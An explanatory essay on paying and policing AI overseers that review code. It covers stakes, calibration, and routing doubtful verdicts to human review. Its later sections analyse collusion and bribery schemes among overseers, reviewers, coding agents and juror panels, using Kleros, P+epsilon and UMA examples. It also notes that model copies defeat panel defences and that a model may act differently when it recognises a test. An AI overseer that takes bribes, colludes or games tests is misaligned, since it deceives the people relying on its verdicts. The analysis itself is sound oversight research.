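Losing its stake on a wrong verdict can make an overseer work harder on the next case. Losses can also show the overseer how often it is wrong, and that feedback would help even without a stake.

Recchia and colleagues' experiment with 192 people included a small test of the first effect. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference to accuracy or calibration. But the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating the participant's questioning, and nobody earned it. Participants also could not lose anything, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of stakes.

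The second effect depends on how many reviews the overseer sees. In the running example, reviewers overturn 42% of the careless verdicts they review, but an overseer that believes it is right 85% of the time expects them to overturn 22%. If it starts out 95% sure of its own figure and considers only the true figure as an alternative, it needs about 60 reviews on average to become 95% sure of the true one. At a 10% review rate, that takes about 600 verdicts. An operator that gives 10,000 verdicts a day could learn this within hours of the reviews coming in, while a person who gives 20 a day would need six working weeks.

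Even then, an overseer that always skims doesn't learn how accurate it would be if it took care. The company can have it judge some planted cases quickly and others thoroughly, then tell it both scores. If the overseer believes the figures, learning that it is 60% accurate when it skims strengthens its incentive to take care as much as raising the stake from $41.67 to $250 would.

Reviews that come mainly from appeals give an overseer a skewed sample of its errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts, most of the overseer's errors were mistaken acceptances, but if it counted only its overturned verdicts, it would conclude that it was too strict.

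Experience doesn't reliably cure overconfidence either. Prasad and Nguyen cite two studies in which people's estimates improved little over repeated trials. The operator of a deployed model can correct its estimates or add its record to the prompt. To correct them, the operator needs a stated probability for each verdict and the result of the review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, likewise argues that a record of acceptances and rejections needs a measure of calibration alongside it.

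### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also make calibration part of a model's training reward, an approach that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies to language models that reason about their uncertainty. One simple reward gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. A model with a probability c of being right that states r earns

c − [(r − c)² + c(1 − c)] = c² − (r − c)²

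on average. It does best by stating r = c, and it earns more as c rises, so the reward favours both honesty and accuracy. A Brier penalty alone would have a loophole. A model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. With the extra point for being right, an honest attempt earns c², which is never less than the zero it would get for the deliberate mistake.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trained AI agents to pass calibrated confidence to one another. The version that read confidence from the model's internal output scores, rather than from a number the model wrote, had the best Brier scores and best separated right from wrong answers in every setting. When this version's confidence was low, the next agent more often searched for more information or revised the answer. Altering the confidence passed along made the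 next agent's own estimates worse, so one overconfident agent can mislead those after it.

Agents that stated their confidence in words did nearly as well on some tasks, but on logic problems their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. Armstrong warns that corrections fitted once to a fixed set of cases get worse when the cases change. For example, an operator might learn from Kaddour and colleagues' tasks that an average estimate of 73% from GPT corresponds to a 35% success rate. If GPT's average estimate were still 73% on a project where 80% of the patches are sound, the correction would lower it to 35%, turning a 7-point underestimate into a 45-point one.

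The operator therefore needs recent reviews of each kind of work. Random audits can supply them, but may yield too few reviews of rare kinds of work for a reliable correction.

### Sending doubtful verdicts to review

A company that can review only some verdicts will want to review the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose an overseer gives 1,000 verdicts a day, 900 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence, and the company can review 100 a day. If 2% of the high-confidence verdicts and 40% of the low-confidence ones are wrong, there are 58 errors. Assuming the reviewer never errs, reviewing all the low-confidence verdicts would expose 40 errors, while reviewing 100 verdicts at random would expose about six.

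If the overseer's confidence is uninformative and 5.8% of both its confident and doubtful verdicts are wrong, reviewing only the doubtful ones still finds about six errors, as many as a random audit would. But the company doesn't review any of the 900 confident verdicts, so it can't discover that about 52 of them are wrong. Moving 20 of the 100 daily reviews to randomly chosen confident verdicts could reveal the problem. Over ten days, the company would expect to find four errors among those 200 verdicts if the overseer's confidence was sound, and nearly 12 if it was uninformative.

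Overconfidence undermines a fixed threshold more directly. A company might have people check only the patches that its AI reviewer rates below 70%. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, ordinary AI reviewers rated 72% of the failing patches at 70% or higher, so those patches would have skipped human review. With the bug-hunting prompt, 45% would have skipped it.

Relying on several models doesn't help much if they are overconfident about the same cases. Before the coding began, three models each predicted whether the attempt would succeed. All three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A company that checked only disagreements would have reviewed 13 tasks in 100 and missed about 76 shared errors. In the bug-hunting reviews, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those, so the company would have missed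 about 27 shared errors per 100 tasks. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that sort security alerts, where the human analyst never receives an alert if the models make the same mistake about it.

Confidence is safer to use for dividing verdicts into groups, provided the company samples every group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) did this to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a large set of exam questions, which was actually 80.54%. The estimates had almost no bias. With 200 human checks, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group got checks in proportion to its size, and 4.56 points when every group got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling by confidence made the estimate only a little more precise.

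A company can also rely on the model's record on similar cases instead of its stated confidence. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) used earlier human checks to learn which tasks the AI found hard, then directed later checks towards them. This method matched the precision of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer checks in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues let a group of models act only if a cautious estimate of their accuracy in similar past cases is high enough. Otherwise, the question goes to a person.

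Wang and colleagues' system never exceeded any of the five tested limits on its wrong-action rate, which ranged from 10% to 30%. At the 15% limit, it acted on 74.9% of the questions in one reasoning benchmark, with a wrong-action rate of 1.1%. At the 10% limit, it sent every question in all five benchmarks to a person, and on the hardest benchmark it did so at every limit.

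## Collusion among overseers, reviewers and those they judge

The $41.67 stake in the running example is just large enough to make an overseer spend $1 on careful work. It gives much weaker protection against an overseer that knows a change is flawed and accepts it because somebody makes that worthwhile. An overseer can strike such a deal with three kinds of partner, and a larger stake affects each deal differently:

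| Who colludes | What they gain | Effect of a larger stake | What exposes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer and the coding agent's operator | The operator gets bad work accepted, and the overseer gets a bribe | Raises the lowest bribe the overseer would take | Random audits, planted flaws, outside challengers |
| Overseer and reviewer | The overseer keeps its stake without working, and the reviewer gets a share of the savings | Raises what the overseer would pay the reviewer | A further review of upheld verdicts, planted wrong verdicts |
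| Overseers on the same panel | All of them save effort or share a bribe | Punishes whoever breaks ranks, if the panel's own majority settles the stakes | Planted cases, review by outsiders |

### What it costs to bribe an overseer

Suppose the overseer has found the flaw in the password change, and the company audits a tenth of all verdicts. The reviewer overturns 90% of wrong acceptances and 10% of right rejections. Accepting the change therefore raises the overseer's average loss by

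0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) × $41.67 = $3.33.

Anyone who would gain more than $3.33 from the acceptance can afford the bribe. If the acceptance is worth $100, the stake has to be $1,250 to deter the bribe, or $125 if the company reviews every verdict. A blockchain system can take only what people have already deposited, as Kleros acknowledges, whereas a court can fine a corrupt official after the fact.

Agarwal and colleagues note that the solver and auditor in AI training may collude too, and cite Becker and Stigler's remedy of making an enforcer's job worth more to them than a bribe. A company could likewise threaten to withdraw future work, but the threat helps only if the company can tell corruption from error. Reviewers overturn about one in 56 of a careful overseer's verdicts, so a company that dismissed operators after a single reversal would soon lose its honest ones.

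The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a side deal between a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor watches the worker on an owner's behalf and sometimes finds evidence that the worker would like to hide. The supervisor can conceal this evidence but can't forge it. The worker will pay for silence up to the amount that disclosure would cost the worker. To prevent this, the owner has to offer the supervisor a reward for disclosure of at least that amount, minus whatever the pair would lose in keeping their deal secret.

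That remedy is harder to apply when the two can create the evidence together. Suppose getting a flawed change accepted is worth $10 to the coding agent's operator. If the company pays the overseer $10 for each proven flaw, the operator can't profit by bribing the overseer to stay quiet. But the pair could then plant a flaw, report it, split the $10 and submit a sound version afterwards. The company could remove that profit by charging the operator $10 per proven flaw. Hiding a real flaw would then be worth $20 to the operator, $10 from the accepted change and $10 from the avoided charge, so the operator could outbid the overseer's $10 reward. Random audits avoid this problem because they don't depend on the overseer's willingness to report.

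A company that runs both the coding agent and the overseer can arrange favourable verdicts without paying a bribe. It would accept losing a $41.67 stake now and then to get $100 of bad work accepted. The buyer of the work can check for favouritism by planting the same flaws in changes from that company's agent and from other agents. If the overseer missed 40 of 200 flaws in its own company's changes and 20 of 200 in the rest, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. It could come from a blind spot that the agent and overseer share, but the buyer can choose another overseer without knowing the cause.

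### Buying the reviewer

A careful overseer in the running example spends $1 on effort and loses 75 cents in forfeits per verdict. If the reviewer upholds everything, the overseer can save the full $1.75. Since the company reviews one verdict in ten, the savings come to $17.50 per review, which the overseer can split with the reviewer.

Once the company has picked a wrong verdict for review, the overseer would pay the reviewer up to $41.67 to uphold it. Raising the stake to $1,250 to deter bribes from the coding side would raise that maximum to $1,250 too. A larger stake therefore makes the overseer harder to bribe but gives it more reason to bribe the reviewer.

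The company can ask the reviewer to stake money too. If an equally accurate third judge rechecks a tenth of the reviews, the reviewer needs about $521 at stake to turn down a $41.67 bribe. The third judge would then need to stake about $6,500, and each further layer would need to stake 12.5 times as much as the one below it. The company can end this chain by having its own staff do the last check, because the company itself bears the cost of bad code.

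Giving the reviewer part of each forfeited stake would make it less willing to uphold bad verdicts. However, a reviewer that profits from reversals can demand payment to uphold a correct verdict.

Random assignment makes deals harder to arrange, but only if the pool is large. If five operators review one another's work, each reviews a quarter of every other operator's verdicts. They could start upholding each other's verdicts without discussing it. Hiding the operators' names helps, unless they recognise each other's style.

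### Bribing larger and larger panels

Kleros has no separate reviewer, so an attacker has to bribe jurors. Bribing two of three jurors is cheap, but the losing party can appeal to panels of 7, 15 and 31. Schuh calculates the cost of preserving a verdict through all of these appeals. Each juror wants a bribe that at least covers the fee they give up and the deposit they expect to lose, or $3.20 with the earlier $1.20 fee and $2 deposit.

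| Panel | Votes needed | Bribes for this panel | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| 7 | 4 | $12.80 | $19.20 |
| 15 | 8 | $25.60 | $44.80 |
| 31 | 16 | $51.20 | $96.00 |

The attacker has to buy 30 votes instead of two, which multiplies the price by 15, but the total is still small. Schuh advises against using such a court for disputes worth more than the minimum cost of corrupting it. For these panels to protect a $10,000 decision, each juror's fee and deposit would have to total more than $333.

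The calculation also assumes that the victim appeals every time. An attacker can pay the victim not to appeal, and Schuh concedes that nothing in the design prevents this. When jurors mistakenly accept flawed code, there may be no victim who knows about it, so the attack costs only $6.40.

Jurors might even accept bribes of less than $3.20. If the attacker's verdict still stands at the end, the bribed jurors count as right and keep their deposits, so a juror who expects the attack to succeed needs hardly any compensation.

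### A bribe that costs nothing

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (January 2015), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a bribe that takes this logic to its limit. He credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The briber promises to pay voters who support the briber's answer the usual reward, P, plus a little extra, ε (epsilon), but only if they end up in the minority.

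Suppose each voter earns $3 for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. The correct verdict is to reject the password change, and the briber wants it accepted. The briber promises $3.10 to everyone who votes to accept if the majority rejects:

| | You vote to reject | You vote to accept, no bribe | You vote to accept, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others reject | $3.00 | $0 | $3.10 |
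| Most others accept | $0 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

With the bribe in place, each voter earns more by accepting, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, they all accept the change and the briber owes nothing. The attack can work even on voters who expect it to fail, as long as they believe the briber would pay if it did. A smart contract holding the money can guarantee that payment.

The table leaves out the case in which a single voter's choice decides the majority. A commenter on DanielVarga's 2015 post *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* objected that accepting can't strictly be the best choice in every case. Suppose 51 of 101 voters reject and 50 accept. The 51 earn $3 each, and any one of them who switched would change the majority and still earn $3. So nobody gains by switching, the correct verdict stands, and the briber has to pay $155.

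Buterin considered a defence like this, in which voters agree to accept just under half of the time to collect the bribe without changing the result, but he pointed out that it tends to fail. If a voter gains by accepting 51% of the time instead of 49%, accepting every time pays even more. A group of 51 voters could keep rejecting only if everyone knew who was supposed to reject, and each of them would rather be one of the 50 who accept and earn the extra 10 cents.

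He also examined two other repairs. One lets the next round of voters decide who deserved the reward in this round, so an attacker has to corrupt every later round too. But a briber who visibly bought one distant round would give voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to go along. The other repair takes a large deposit from voters in the minority, and takes more of it the closer the vote is. This forces the briber to promise more than the deposit, but a successful attack would still cost nothing. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (February 2015) stated the general problem that an attack is free for anyone strong enough to succeed.

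### Kleros's replies

Lesaege and colleagues cite Buterin's mixed voting as an answer to the attack, without mentioning that he thought it would unravel. Their better argument rests on the "lone voice of reason" effect, which gives the whole pot to a juror who alone refuses the bribe if a later panel reverses the ruling. With the earlier fees and deposits, a panel of M jurors has a pot of M × $3.20. The briber has to promise each juror more than that, so the total promise grows with the square of the panel size:

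- $28.80 for a panel of 3
- $156.80 for a panel of 7
- $720 for a panel of 15.

The briber gets all of this back if the attack succeeds, but must first have the money to lock up. The briber can get around even this by restricting the offer to whichever panel turns out to be the last, since no later panel can then vindicate a juror who refused the bribe. Jurors on earlier panels have less reason to accept that offer, because an appeal may leave them with neither the bribe nor their deposit.

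Kleros's last resort is to split its token, PNK. After the final appeal, every holder would vote on the case and state how much support a different outcome would need before they would join a split in its favor. If enough holders were willing, the system would divide into two copies with separate tokens. An attacker who had bought half of all PNK would win the case but might be left with tokens for a court that nobody wanted to use. In 2020, Lesaege and colleagues described this vote as a proposal, though the community could copy the system manually without it.

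Splitting the token doesn't help the victim in the disputed case, because the majority outcome still settles the payment. The threat of a split deters an attacker only if they care about the token's price. A split could also break up the community over an honest disagreement, so holders would set their own thresholds.

A bribed holder cares even less about the price than an attacker who had to buy half of the tokens. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* makes this argument about blockchain miners. When many small participants share control, each one hardly affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage. Suppose 100 holders have $1,000 each in tokens, and a successful attack would halve the price. If one holder's vote changes the chance of success by 2 percentage points, voting with the attacker costs that holder $10 on average. The attacker could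 buy 51 votes for little more than $510, though a successful attack would cost those 51 holders $25,500 in total.

### The bribes that jurors turned down

In July 2018, Kleros began a trial that shows how people respond to these bribes. Participants submitted pictures for a list of "Doges" (Doge is a dog from an internet meme). Anyone could challenge a picture, and jurors with PNK at stake decided whether it showed a Doge. Kleros offered rewards for getting a cat onto the list, to give people a reason to cheat.

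Some submitters wrote in their pictures that they would share their winnings with jurors who voted for them. These offers bought few votes, since jurors had no reason to trust a stranger's promise. Others used smart contracts to guarantee P + epsilon bribes in seven disputes. Of the 163 votes cast by jurors who couldn't lose by accepting, only 33 (20%) supported the briber.

One of the seven disputes went through five appeals. On the last panel, where jurors knew that nobody could appeal again, 24 of 122 votes (20%) supported the briber's answer, down from 22 of 53 (42%) on the panel before it. In another dispute, the bribe worked for two rounds, until a community member appealed to a third panel, which was offered no bribe and rejected the picture 14–0.

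Kleros calculated that if people willing to take bribes held half of the staked tokens, a result this low would occur less than one time in a million. That overstates the certainty, because many votes came from the same people. Only 49 addresses staked tokens in the first 22 sessions, and most jurors who were offered several bribes either took them all or refused them all.

For AI overseers, the jurors' reasons for refusing matter more than the percentage. The jurors may have wanted Kleros to succeed, or suspected a trick in the code. It took effort to work out why accepting the bribe was safe, and several jurors said the bribes were too small. An AI model that can read the contract and compare the payoffs in seconds would see the advantage more easily, so the human result is weak evidence that AI jurors would refuse.

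### The UMA vote of March 2025

When votes are weighted by the number of tokens held, a large holder can sway the result without bribing anyone. UMA, a service that supplies answers to blockchain programs, settles disputes this way. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless it is challenged within a set time. If it is challenged, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and the token-weighted result is final.

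Polymarket, a betting site, uses UMA to decide who has won. In March 2025, it had a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. The market paid out on "yes", although the two countries had not signed a deal. According to Schuh, one actor with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome. In a simple majority vote, someone with a quarter of the votes needs only a third of the remaining votes to win.

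Polymarket told users that the result went against their expectations and its own clarification of the rules. It promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat but refused refunds, saying this wasn't a market failure.

The size of the holder's vote doesn't show why they voted "yes". A voter who had bet on "yes" would profit directly. But UMA also rewards voters who match the result and takes a little from those who don't, so a voter with no bet could have chosen "yes" just because others seemed likely to.

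The same suspicion arose that summer over a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, reports that the market attracted more than $200 million in bets. The BBC and other outlets described what Zelensky wore to a NATO summit as a suit, and the market at first resolved to "yes". UMA's token holders disputed this, and the answer became "no". Hall argues that when large holders can decide markets they have bet on, trust suffers even if they vote fairly.

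In August 2025, UMA's voters voted to let only people on an approved list propose answers to Polymarket's questions. This should reduce careless proposals and unnecessary disputes. The change kept the token-weighted vote, so it didn't address the power of large token holders.

UMA's main protection is the value of its token. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* explains that this value should fall if the service proves corrupt. The protection weakens as the bet gets larger. A holder with $20 million in tokens who won $1 million by voting dishonestly would still profit if the token's price fell by less than 5%.

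Drawing jurors at random limits a large holder more directly. By Schuh's formula, someone with 25% of the stake would have a majority on 16% of three-person panels but only about 0.1% of 31-person panels. Larger panels favor a holder with more than half the stake. Someone with 60% would have a majority on 65% of the three-person panels and about 87% of the 31-person panels.

### Copying without an agreement

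Judges who are paid for agreeing can act together without a bribe or a conspiracy. The simplest way is to wait and copy earlier votes. In the Doge trial, votes were visible as soon as jurors cast them, so a late voter could have joined the winning side. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* tests for this by counting the votes that jurors cast for the losing side after the other side had already won, since copiers would cast very few of them.

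Across 26 split rounds, jurors cast 35 losing votes, 11 of them after the majority was settled. If the votes had been cast in random order, an average of 13.25 losing votes would have come after that point, and there would have been 11 or fewer about 32% of the time. The trial gave no convincing evidence of copying, but it was too small to rule out a moderate amount.

Always voting for the most common answer didn't pay either. About 70% of all votes were for "not Doge", yet a juror who always voted that way would have lost 48.9 more deposits than they won, before counting fees. Most panels were unanimous, so voting with the majority usually earned nothing from other jurors' deposits, while each vote against it lost a full deposit.

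Jurors did converge on a shared answer to one kind of question. The court's written policy asked only whether a picture contained a Doge. Eleven disputed pictures showed both a Doge and a cat, so under that wording they belonged on the list. Jurors accepted two early ones but rejected the other nine, and the share of votes for "Doge" fell significantly over time. Kleros describes this as a kind of precedent, which made later rulings predictable. A panel of overseers could settle in the same way on a reading of the rules that its employer never intended, and a member who followed the written policy would then lose money.

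Specialist knowledge can also be a handicap. The rulers of Venice were called doges, so a portrait of one arguably belongs on the list. A juror who knows this may still vote against the portrait because they expect the other jurors not to know it.

Some validators on Bittensor, a network that pays them to score the work of AI models, have copied scores that others had published, which saved them the cost of testing the models. The network now lets its projects hide new scores for a while, so that copiers can see only old ones. This helps only if the correct scores change in the meantime.

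### Sealed votes and secret proofs

The sealed votes available in Kleros courts prevent jurors from copying each other, but a juror can still prove to a briber how they voted. The juror hands over the vote and the random number used to encode it, which anyone can check against the public record. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) traces this worry to earlier electronic voting researchers, who warned that people could sell their votes if they had receipts for them.

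Lesaege and colleagues propose letting anyone who obtains such proof of a juror's vote before voting closes take the juror's deposit. A juror who gave a briber this proof would have to trust the briber not to take the deposit. Lesaege and colleagues admit that jurors could get around this by proving their votes by other cryptographic means, or by signing a contract that destroys money if they vote differently. A stronger approach lets jurors change their votes until the deadline, so an early proof is of little use to a briber.

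In a company, the overseer's operator could just as easily tell the coding agent's operator the overseer's verdict. But the company can avoid publishing the verdicts and the judges' names more easily than it could on a public blockchain.

### When every judge is the same model

Most of these defences assume that judges decide separately, which copies of one model don't do:

| Defence | With separate judges | If all judges are copies of one model |
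|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The briber can't tell in advance whom to pay | Any copy gives much the same verdict |
| Sealed votes | Judges can't copy one another | The copies agree without looking |
| Larger panels | The briber has to buy more votes | A larger panel repeats the same verdict |
| Reward for lone correct dissent | Holding out can pay | Hardly anyone dissents |
| Outside reviewer | Catches deals and shared mistakes | Still works if its errors differ from the model's |
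| Planted cases | Expose judges who don't look | Still work for the kinds of flaw the company plants |

Suppose each judge has a 20% chance of accepting a corrupt offer. If 31 judges decide separately, the chance that a majority accepts is less than one in 10,000. If the judges are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is still 20%. But if that model reliably refuses such offers, the whole panel will too. A company can estimate how often a model accepts by making it test offers before deployment, though the model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

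*Peer Prediction and Schelling-Point Oracles* (George, 2025) discusses another way to reward knowledgeable minorities. Each judge gives an answer and predicts how many others will agree, and the "surprisingly popular" answer is the one that gets more votes than the judges predicted. If 35% of a panel rejects the password change when the average prediction was 15%, the rejection may reflect knowledge that the majority lacks. This could help a mixed panel, but a panel of copies of one model would have no knowledgeable minority.

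Hall would accept a single model as judge and proposes fixing the exact model and prompt before betting opens. He argues that a model owns no tokens, has no stake in the result and can't take a bribe. Using a model would have kept a large UMA holder from deciding a market. Hall recognises that it would also move the manipulation elsewhere, because someone could plant false information in the sources the model reads. In one earlier market on territory in Ukraine, somebody allegedly edited the online map that determined the result. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, an investor in the industry. His main test of a judge is that traders can predict it, whereas a company reviewing code needs the judge to be right.

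If different operators run copies of the same model, each operator still has its own deposit to lose. But if one operator runs the whole panel under several names, a Kleros-style settlement only moves money between its own accounts, because the losing jurors' deposits go to the winning ones. The operator would have something to lose only if the company kept the forfeited deposits or paid them to an outside reviewer.
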